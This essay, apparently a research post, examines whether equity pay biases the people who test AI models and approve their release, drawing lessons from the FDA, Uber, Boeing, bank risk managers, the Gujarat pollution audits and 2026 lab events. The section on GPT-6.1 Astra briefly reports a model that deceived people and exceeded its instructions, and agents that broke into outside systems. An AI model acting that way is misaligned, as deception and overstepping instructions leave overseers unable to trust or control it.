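Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA decisions bunched together in the weeks before review deadlines. In the original analysis, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal by the company, compared with drugs approved at other times. They had 4.4 times the odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the true ratio for withdrawals could have been anywhere from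 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA officials challenged the finding in the same journal, arguing that the data contained errors and that a corrected analysis did not support it. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and defended the result. In a 2012 study, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the final stage of discussion inside the agency.

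The studies did not find that drugs approved after the deadline caused at least as many problems as those approved just before it. They should have if the only explanation were that difficult applications take longer and so finish close to the deadline.

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found a similar pattern with less formal deadlines. In several countries, regulators approved more drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before major holidays. Those drugs later had more reports of serious harm, including deaths, than drugs approved at other times. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers were trying to finish pending work, since no quota or bonus explained the dates.

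A person who reviews safety evidence can therefore work less carefully near a deadline even if her pay doesn't depend on meeting it. Her manager's expectations or her own wish to finish may be enough. This evidence comes from another field, but a risk evaluator at an AI lab who must report before a planned launch is in much the same position as an FDA reviewer near a deadline.

### Uber's tests in Arizona

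On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, to prevent sudden stops for false alarms. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but this was off while Uber's software was driving.

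The board concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its driverless-car unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The board did not list bonuses among the causes.

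News reports add evidence of pressure to show progress. *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the cars had trouble meeting a target of 13 miles between interventions by the operator. Staff were also preparing a demonstration ride for Uber's new chief executive, and the unit hoped to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. According to The Information, Robbie Miller, a departing manager in Uber's self-driving truck group, warned executives by email five days before the crash that cars were being damaged nearly every other day.

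Press reports also suggest that Uber tied some pay to milestones. Its 2016 purchase of the self-driving truck company Otto was reportedly worth about $680 million in Uber stock if Otto's team met its targets. Later reports, citing unnamed employees, described bonuses in the driverless-car unit for reaching milestones. But none of these reports connects a particular payment to the one-second delay, the removal of the second operator or any other decision that contributed to Herzberg's death. Staff could have made the same choices to impress a new chief executive.

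### Google's payouts for driverless-car engineers

Google tried a different kind of incentive in its driverless-car project, now Waymo. Barr and Bergen (2017) described it for Bloomberg in *One Reason Staffers Quit Google's Car Project? The Company Paid Them So Much*. Beginning in 2010, Google set aside bonuses and equity for team members and later multiplied them by a figure based on the project's estimated value. One person's multiplier was 16, which would have turned $500,000 of awards built up over four years into $8 million.

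The plan gave engineers at a large, diversified company an incentive much like the one start-up employees have. Because the payout depended on several years of growth in value, it put less pressure on them to meet any single date than a launch bonus would. There is no public evidence that the plan made the team test its cars less carefully.

The plan's clearest effect was that several experienced members left after Google made the first large payments in late 2015. Barr and Bergen report that they had become so rich that they no longer needed the job. Anthony Levandowski, who received about $120 million from Google, co-founded Otto, and others started or joined rival driverless-car companies. Some were also frustrated by the project's slow progress toward a commercial product, so the money may have made leaving easier without being the reason for it.

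A large payout, like a tender offer, makes an employee freer to object or resign, but it can also help her start a competing company. At an AI lab, the same freedom could lead to more warnings from former staff and to more companies racing to release models.

### Schedule, cost and pay at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave it false readings. A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated, and its Democratic staff published the results in 2020 in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

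The committee's staff found heavy pressure to keep the aircraft cheap and on schedule, because Boeing was competing with a new model from Airbus. Managers displayed a countdown clock in a conference room and cut the hours planned for some testing. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before they could fly the MAX. Like the bonus for meeting a launch date, this penalty was all or nothing, but the company would have paid it, not its engineers.

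Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training gave it a reason to play down how much MCAS changed the aircraft's behaviour. The investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

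At Boeing, the employees most like a lab's risk evaluators were the authorized representatives, whom the company paid to check the aircraft's compliance with safety rules on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not cover whether the pressure came through their pay.

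Senior executives had more obvious financial incentives. They held Boeing stock, and their annual bonuses depended on cash flow, earnings and revenue (Boeing later added safety measures). A cheap aircraft delivered on time would have helped all three financial measures. But personal pay was not among the five main themes of the House report, and the investigators did not compare the decisions of people who had more to gain with those of people who had less. The records show that Boeing's commercial interests influenced the design, but this could have happened even if everyone involved had earned a fixed salary.

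### Where pay itself mattered

The strongest evidence that rewards changed technical staff's decisions comes from AstraZeneca, where scientists produced molecules that did more to meet targets than to help the research. Even there, nobody has measured how much of the later improvement came from changing the rewards. Guenzel and Liu found only a statistical link between chief executives' wealth and delayed drug projects, and it doesn't cover the scientists below them. At Google, pay probably affected who stayed, but no one has connected it to a safety decision.

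Nobody has shown that personal pay caused the choices at Uber or Boeing, and the deadline effect at the FDA appeared without any reward for approval. An AI lab that abolished launch bonuses but kept fixed release dates could therefore leave its evaluators under much of the same pressure.

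## How to pay the people who test models and approve releases

Unlike the FDA's drug reviewers, risk evaluators at AI labs usually hold equity in the company whose products they assess. That equity may lose value if they report a danger that delays a release. The evaluator in the earlier example gained only $5,000 on average by favoring release, but executives and directors rely on her results, so even a slight bias in her reports can affect their decisions.

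### The case for paying evaluators in cash

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, argued that nearly everyone responsible for raising the alarm at an AI company could lose a huge sum by doing so, and that companies could avoid this by paying those people in cash. One reader wanted to remove equity from all technical and policy staff, so that many more people could judge the danger without a financial stake in the answer.

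Paying evaluators in cash would end their direct interest in the share price and reduce what they would lose if dismissed. Two years into her job, the hypothetical engineer described at the start had 24,000 unvested units worth $1.44 million, up from $600,000 when the lab granted them. If the lab dismissed her and a new employer gave her stock at the original rate of $300,000 a year, she would receive $600,000 over the next two years and end up $840,000 worse off. An evaluator who had received that $300,000 a year in cash would lose nothing if she found equal pay elsewhere.

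A lab could easily undo this benefit by offering her a large cash bonus for staying four years, because she would again have something to forfeit. If the lab were publicly listed, she could also use her cash to buy its shares, so the lab would have to forbid that. Equity she already owned would be harder to deal with, since a lock-up might prevent her from selling it for months.

### Warnings that cost the speaker money

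The main objection in the discussion of Scholl's proposal is that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it stands to lose money. If an evaluator with $10 million of equity asks her company to cancel a release, her colleagues know that she isn't doing it lightly.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for an evaluator who tests 100 models. She finds a serious danger in 10 of them and has only a minor worry about 30 others.

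| How she is paid and what she reports | Warnings about serious dangers | Warnings about minor worries | Share of warnings that are serious | Serious dangers she doesn't report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash, and she reports everything | 10 | 30 | 25% | 0 |
| Equity, and she drops only minor worries | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| Equity, and she also drops half the serious dangers | 5 | 10 | 33% | 5 |

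Equity makes her warnings more credible only because it discourages her from giving some of them. That helps if she drops only the minor worries. In the last row, her colleagues still have more reason to believe each warning than if she were paid in cash, but the company never learns about five serious dangers.

One reply was that an evaluator should simply estimate the risk, and the company should then take the action it had chosen in advance for that level of risk. On this view, the company's process is already broken if the outcome depends on how much her warning cost her. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed but did not expect labs to have a process that worked so well, and still favored paying evaluators in cash.

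The objection also depends on who hears the warning. Colleagues may trust someone who will lose money alongside them, but outsiders often dismiss warnings from people with equity as advertising for the power of the company's models. Jacob Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss because he had given up his equity in Anthropic.

### Outsiders, cost and the people at the top

Separate pay could also make evaluators seem like outsiders. The same commenter suggested that staff would accept a costly decision more readily from people they saw as part of their own group. Nobody has tested this at a lab, and group loyalty could also make an evaluator reluctant to disappoint her colleagues.

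Others in the discussion worried about the cost. One estimated that large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of 1,000 people would take roughly $600 million a year in cash. Another pointed out that only a small fraction of them evaluate risk. Pay has risen since then, but replacing equity only for evaluators would still cost much less. If OpenAI had 100 evaluators and replaced average stock pay of $1.5 million for each, it would need $150 million a year, or about 1% of its 2025 revenue. The company would also give away fewer shares, which would offset some of that expense.

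Cash is hard to make as attractive as equity. An early Anthropic employee who had taken cash instead of options, at the options' value on the grant date, would have missed almost all of their later gain. A lab cannot promise evaluators the same gains as their colleagues without tying the evaluators' pay to the share price again. It could offer them a higher fixed amount instead, which would appeal most to people who value certainty or doubt that the company will keep growing. Those may be good qualities in an evaluator, but a lab might struggle to hire enough such people.

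The lab would also have to define who counts as an evaluator. Researchers would switch pay schemes each time they moved between building and testing models, which could discourage them from moving.

Paying cash instead of equity would work least well for the people who approve releases, because no salary could replace a stake like Dario Amodei's $20 billion in Anthropic. The alternative is to give some of the power over releases to people without equity, such as Anthropic's trustees, although the trustees don't decide on individual releases.

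One commenter suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then giving them a huge prize. But few people could afford to work on those terms, and an evaluator who was short of money would be easier to influence. Another suggested "windfall equity," which would pay out only if AI safely brought the world enormous benefits. This would reward the right outcome, but someone would have to judge, perhaps decades later, whether it had happened.

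### Joe Carlsmith's equity in Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to decide whether to take equity when he joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on the character of its model, Claude. Scholl asked him publicly why he was comfortable taking it when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or a release was unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the equity would do a lot to remove it. He planned to accept the equity for now and to reconsider if his role or his view of the risks changed. He wanted the money partly to donate, but also for his own security, his family and the freedom to choose later work. He added that someone on a cash salary could also avoid making trouble for fear of losing that salary.

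Carlsmith distinguished between a lab that pays safety staff in cash, with total pay equal to their colleagues', and a lab that offers equity and leaves individuals to refuse it. At the second lab, an evaluator can avoid the conflict of interest only by giving up a large part of her pay. Carlsmith thought that expecting this of safety staff would make their jobs less attractive to strong researchers who care about both safety and money. This is a good reason for the lab to change the terms itself rather than rely on staff to refuse equity.

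Another Anthropic employee wrote that their equity had almost no influence on what they argued for inside the company, and that they had made a binding pledge to give half of it to charity. A critic replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

A pledge also leaves the donor with an interest in the share price. According to the employee, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their equity. Suppose someone with a $10 million stake pledges half, and the value of the match rises and falls with the share price. If a delayed release lowers the price by 3%, she loses $150,000 and her charities lose $600,000. If she cares as much about the charities' money as her own, that combined loss of $750,000 matters more to her than the $300,000 she would have lost without the pledge.

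### How auditors and bank risk staff are paid

Financial auditors already work under a rule like the one Scholl wants. In the United States, an accounting firm generally may not audit a listed company if the firm, a member of the audit team or that person's immediate family owns the company's shares. The firm also may not charge a fee that depends on what the audit finds.

However, the client still pays the auditor's fee, which can give the auditor a strong reason to keep the client even without owning its shares. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for services other than auditing.

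Banks employ their own risk managers, who resemble a lab's evaluators more closely. Under international principles that regulators adopted in 2009, banks should pay risk staff independently of the business areas they oversee. A manager who checks the mortgage desk's loans, for example, should not receive a bonus based on the desk's profits. The principles do not stop her from owning shares in the bank, and European rules require banks to pay part of some senior risk managers' bonuses in shares or similar instruments.

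This separation works better at a large bank, where one desk's profits may hardly affect the share price, than it would at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose share value depends heavily on their models. Those two companies would have to go further than the banking principles to achieve the same independence. Google DeepMind's evaluators hold Alphabet shares, so their position is closer to that of a bank's risk staff.

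Some evidence suggests that strong risk managers make banks safer. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength and independence of risk management at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. Banks that scored higher in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that later caused large losses, and they traded fewer derivatives off their balance sheets. The published version also reports that these banks had fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis.

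The link need not be causal, because a cautious bank might both appoint strong risk managers and avoid risky investments. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this, and for differences in how closely chief executives' pay followed performance. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk* raises the possibility that, under the rules that followed the crisis, a bank might appoint a risk officer only because the law requires one and then treat the requirement as a nuisance.

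The study's measure of strength includes the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, as a sign of the risk officer's standing in the bank. If pay signals standing in the same way at a lab, evaluators who gave up equity without receiving more cash could lose influence as well as money. However, the study does not compare risk managers paid in cash with those paid in shares.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

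The best evidence on paying inspectors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, each heavily polluting plant there had to choose and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported the results to the state regulator.

On paper, the regulator could remove the license of any auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. The low price suggests that some auditors did not take all the measurements.

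*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They put a randomly chosen half of 473 plants under new rules. The table lists the changes and a possible AI equivalent for each.

| Usual practice | New rule | Possible equivalent for AI labs |
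| --- | --- | --- |
| The plant chose its auditor | The researchers assigned one at random | A regulator assigns evaluators to labs |
| The plant negotiated and paid the fee | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees | Labs pay into a fund that pays the evaluators |
| The regulator did little to check the readings | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of them | A separate team reruns a random sample of tests |
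| Accuracy did not affect the fee | In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more | Evaluators earn more if the reruns confirm their results |

The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to check the accuracy of the usual reports. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, including 73% just below it. The engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

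Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the program.

Plants also polluted less once the regulator had more accurate reports. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because of cleaner wastewater, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, because the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst violations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

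These results do not show that changing how auditors are paid is enough. The new rules were introduced together, and Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected each rule's effect to depend on the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a lenient auditor would have attracted more work even with a fixed fee. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing readings.

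Some of the evidence suggests that particular parts of the program mattered. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the researchers introduced bonuses for accuracy. But all the auditors in the program became eligible for the bonuses at once, so the comparison was not randomized. Repeat measurements may also have had their own effect, because auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after engineers had recently checked their work.

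An AI lab could copy the repeat checks without waiting for a new law. Suppose an evaluator falsifies the results of ten tests, and a second team has an independent 20% chance of rerunning each one. The team then has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of rerunning at least one of them. That would discourage her from inventing results, but it would not reveal whether she had chosen tests that a dangerous model could pass. AI evaluations are also harder to check than pollution readings, which have a legal limit and standard methods of measurement, because evaluators often have to judge what a test result means.

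The plants' response is also harder to reproduce in AI labs. The plants cleaned up because an outside authority could punish them, whereas a lab's own executives usually decide what to do about an evaluator's report. Even with honest evaluators, a lab may release a dangerous model if nobody with power over the lab acts on their findings.

### Who pays the outside auditors of AI labs

In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire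 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

An outside auditor without shares in the lab would gain nothing from a higher share price. But if the lab chooses and pays its auditor, as the word "hire" suggests, the auditor has a reason to avoid displeasing it. The auditors in Gujarat had the same problem before the experiment. Suppose an auditing firm earns $1 million a year in profit from one lab and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of the lab replacing the firm immediately by 30 percentage points, the report costs the firm $1.5 million on average.

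Illinois has gone further than the voluntary pledges. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) explains that a law signed in July will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) would bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the results.

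These terms resemble the rules for financial auditors and have the same weakness, because the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. The amendment does not expressly forbid the auditor's staff from owning shares in the developer, although the audit report must list their conflicts of interest. The audit checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe.

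Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the law relies on a profession that does not yet exist. With only a handful of labs to audit, a new firm might depend on one of them for much of its income. Duflo and colleagues suggest, however, that auditors in a market with few firms have more reason to protect their reputations, though they add that this incentive has not been enough to keep American financial reporting reliable. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

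A regulator that assigned auditors and paid them from fees on all the labs would come closest to the system in Gujarat. It would need enough qualified firms to choose from. Frequent reassignment could be wasteful, because each new auditor would have to learn how the lab's models and safeguards work. Longer assignments would reduce this repeated work and still prevent the lab from dismissing an auditor it disliked.

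Government testers do not depend on fees from labs, but they can face political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes how officials at the federal AI testing center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about their independence.

Outside audits will not replace a lab's own evaluators, who can test a model while the company is still building it. No frontier lab is publicly known to pay its evaluators on different terms from other technical staff. In the 2024 discussion, a commenter cited job listings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as signs that safety staff there received equity. Anthropic's prospectus gives only company-wide totals. The Illinois amendment requires auditors to assess whether a developer has given enough power to the senior staff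 responsible for its safety controls. Auditors could also examine how the developer pays those staff, but the amendment does not require it.

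## How much pay explains beside belief, rivalry and loyalty

Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity makes a lab safer only if equity was influencing their judgment. A researcher who wants to release a model may own $10 million of the company's shares. She may also expect the model to help cure diseases, distrust the lab that would overtake hers, hope for a promotion or fear letting her team down. Like her shares, each of these gives her a reason to support the release, so her support alone does not show which reasons influenced her.

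The explanations do predict different behavior in other situations.

| Explanation | Behavior it predicts that pay does not |
| --- | --- |
| AI will do great good | People without equity also favor release, and staff push for useful releases that earn nothing |
| A careful lab must stay ahead | Staff accept a delay if they trust the lab that would take the lead |
| Rivalry | Staff hurry after a competitor's launch even if their wealth barely depends on their own model |
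| Status and promotion | Staff on fixed salaries also avoid unpopular findings, especially before a promotion decision |
| Loyalty to colleagues | Silence and objections cluster by team, whatever each member owns |
| Optimists choose to work at labs | New staff rate the dangers as low from their first day, and their views don't change as their equity grows |

No lab has published data that test these predictions, so the evidence comes from other industries and from a few public acts by lab staff.

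### What staff believe

Suppose 1,000 researchers estimate the chance that a new kind of model will cause a serious accident, and their answers are spread evenly between 0 and 10%. Only those who put it below 4% are willing to build the model, so the lab's staff estimate the risk at 2% on average, compared with 5% for the whole group. If the group's average is right, the staff underestimate the risk by more than half. Pay has not affected anyone's judgment in this example, so paying the staff in cash instead of equity would not change their estimates.

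Labs also attract people who fear AI, because they may want the most careful company to lead. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety there "has taken a backseat to shiny products." He then took a nearly identical job at Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, saw this as a sign that researchers choose employers partly for their commitment to safety. Leike's pay at the two companies is not public. Anthropic's later rise in value probably made the move profitable, but he could not have counted on that in 2024.

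Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said of lab staff that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If equity mainly worked by making people underestimate danger, senior staff should worry least, because they usually own the most. The quote is only one person's impression, though, and senior staff may worry more because they see more of the evidence. The researcher thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which supports two of the explanations.

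*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) separates belief from incentive in banking by looking at the homes bought by managers who packaged mortgages into securities. These managers bought more housing during the boom and did no better than lawyers and stock analysts with no connection to housing. If they had known a crash was coming and kept selling the securities for their bonuses, they would probably have been careful with their own money, so they seem to have believed in what they were selling.

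The study could not rule out that their bonuses helped them believe it. The study would also be hard to repeat at an AI lab, because an employee who calls a model safe and then sells her shares may privately doubt that it is, or may just be following the usual advice not to keep all her wealth in one company.

### Competitors, careers and colleagues

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how competition can cancel out one company's restraint. The US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models because the company refused to drop its limits on military use. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. An executive who expects a rival to do whatever she refuses to do may see little point in refusing, even if she owns no shares.

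The wealth of Google DeepMind's staff depends much less on any single model than that of OpenAI's staff. If DeepMind's evaluators still cut testing short after a competitor's launch as often as OpenAI's do, rivalry would explain the behavior better than personal wealth. Nobody outside the companies has the data to make this comparison.

Promotion is harder to separate from pay because it brings a raise. But career concerns can make an employee cautious about disagreeing even if her income doesn't depend on the company's results. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found that young fund managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after poor results, and that they chose more conventional investments. A junior evaluator may similarly be reluctant to be the only person who calls a model unsafe, because her colleagues would remember it if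 she were wrong, whereas she would share the blame for a mistake the majority made.

Status can also make people bolder. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report, elite researchers have publicly criticized their employers' decisions and pushed executives toward stronger safety measures. Their pay packages can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, so they should be the quietest if the amount at stake decided who kept quiet. They may speak because they are hard to replace and could easily find another job. If so, the chance of being fired matters more than how much equity they hold.

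Loyalty can also work for or against safety, since someone loyal to her team may stay silent about a danger that someone loyal to the mission would report. Loyalty may explain why so many OpenAI employees with few or no shares to sell signed the November 2023 letter supporting Sam Altman. Korbak and colleagues, the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, were loyal to the company's mission. They wrote that it had been "central to our lives" and urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to it.

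### The petition to pace AI development

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published a petition called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signers wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and were not asking for an immediate one.

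In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signers. By August 2 it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signers included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 were from OpenAI.

The signers may not have been acting against their financial interest, even though slower progress could reduce the value of their equity. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests one reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated.

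Suppose an employee has $10 million of equity in one of two equally large labs. If one lab slows down alone, it loses 3% of its value to the other. If both slow down, each loses 1% because the whole industry grows more slowly. Each lab that races adds a 2% chance of an accident that would halve the value of both. Based on these invented figures, the table shows how the employee's average wealth would change compared with both labs racing.

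| | The other lab races | The other lab slows down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her lab races | $0 | +$400,000 |
| Her lab slows down | −$200,000 | +$100,000 |

She is better off financially if her own lab races, whatever the other lab does. But she would be $100,000 richer under an agreement that made both labs slow down than if both raced. Financial self-interest alone could therefore lead her to oppose every delay at her own company and still sign the petition.

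Anthropic's position fits this pattern. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company will not slow development on its own and wants the whole industry to act. A leading lab may have another reason to support a general slowdown, which could make it harder for weaker competitors to catch up. In an article on the petition, Mowshowitz notes that almost no staff from SpaceX's AI unit, which is behind the leaders, signed it.

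The financial case for signing depends on how much a joint slowdown would lower each lab's value. If the drop were 3% instead of 1%, the employee would lose $100,000 on average, and she would have a financial reason to oppose the slowdown. The drop could easily be that large at Anthropic, because its core business plan, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, is to automate AI research, which the petition's signers are asking for the means to slow.

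The signature counts give little support to the idea that equity stopped people from signing. On the evening the petition appeared, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google had signed, according to figures from Andrew Trask that Mowshowitz quotes. Google's staff signed least often, though they had the least to lose. However, Anthropic has long recruited people who worry about AI, and its chief executive had signed. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include many people who don't work on AI research.

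Employees gave up very little by signing the petition. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so an employee could sign without defying her managers and might even please them. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, kept their names private. Some may have feared for their careers, while others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. Jacob Coxon's name is on the first day's list, but signing didn't cost him money, whereas resigning from Anthropic less than two months later did.

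The signers also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments from Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. We therefore can't infer much from a signature about what someone would do if their own lab had to give up a release.

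### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's work on safety systems, said the model did badly in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). She said it deceived people more than earlier models did and was more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

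News of the decision came a day before OpenAI's annual event for developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. If the company's leaders had cared only about revenue over the next few weeks, they would have released the model.

But shelving the new version of Astra may have been the better choice for shareholders. OpenAI still had an earlier version on sale and planned to build later ones from the same underlying model, so it lost much less than the full value of its work. Suppose that shelving the new version lowered the company's value by 1%, and that releasing it would have carried a 4% chance of an accident that halved that value. Someone with $10 million of equity would lose $100,000 if the company shelved it and $200,000 on average if the company released it, so she would favor shelving it even if she cared only about her shares.

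These inputs are guesses, but the company did face a real risk. OpenAI's agents had already broken into outside organizations' systems, and another incident could have brought new regulation. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to list their shares, and had to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe.

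Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a way of advertising how powerful the model was. He thought this unlikely to be the whole story, partly because investors had begun to react badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI has not published who made the decision, what equity they held or how close they came to releasing the model. The case shows that a lab with strong commercial incentives can hold back a flawed model, but without that information we can't tell whether conscience or self-interest was responsible.

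A lab can also benefit from a model it withholds from the public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model, known only as Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Its staff were already using the model heavily for coding and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If such a model speeds up the company's research, shareholders may gain from it even though it has no customers, while any danger from using it inside the company remains.

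### Staff who doubt their own models

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. She relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

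These doubts are evidence against the simplest version of the claim about pay, that people with valuable shares convince themselves their products are safe. But an employee can have doubts, and describe them to a reporter who protects her identity, without putting her job or equity at much risk. If she worries but stays, she could be staying to keep her unvested equity, or she could equally be staying because she thinks a less worried person would replace her.

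More than two dozen sources are too few to show how common the doubts are at companies with thousands of employees. Alarmed people also have more reason than others to talk to a reporter.

Employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. The companies disputed this. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed part of one model's training to improve security.

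People tend to overestimate how much money influences others. In one study from *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (Miller and Ratner, 1998), students expected a payment to affect other students' willingness to give blood much more than it did. The employees' fear that their executives are greedy is therefore weak evidence that pay drives the executives' decisions, even though employees know them far better than outsiders do. The same bias could mislead anyone who studies the subject, including economists.

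### Giving the equity away

Some lab staff plan to give away part of their wealth. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its equity donation program. Newer staff receive a one-for-one match, while longer-serving staff receive three-for-one. By one estimate, the employees' own pledges total about $23 billion. The co-founders' revocable 80% pledges were worth $112 billion at the offer price.

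People who give away most of their shares are probably not working mainly to get rich. But they still have an interest in the share price, as the earlier example of a matched pledge showed. In the days after the listing, the price fell from about $95 to $87.64, which reduced the estimated combined value of the company's charitable fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares from $156 billion to $144 billion. Someone who hopes to prevent malaria deaths may care more about that $12 billion loss than about any change in her own wealth.

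A pledge to give away shares makes the financial pressure against delaying a release less selfish, but no weaker. A co-founder with $20 billion of shares who pledged 80% of them would keep $4 billion. If a delayed release lowered the share price by 3%, he would lose $120 million from the part he meant to keep, and his charities would lose $480 million.

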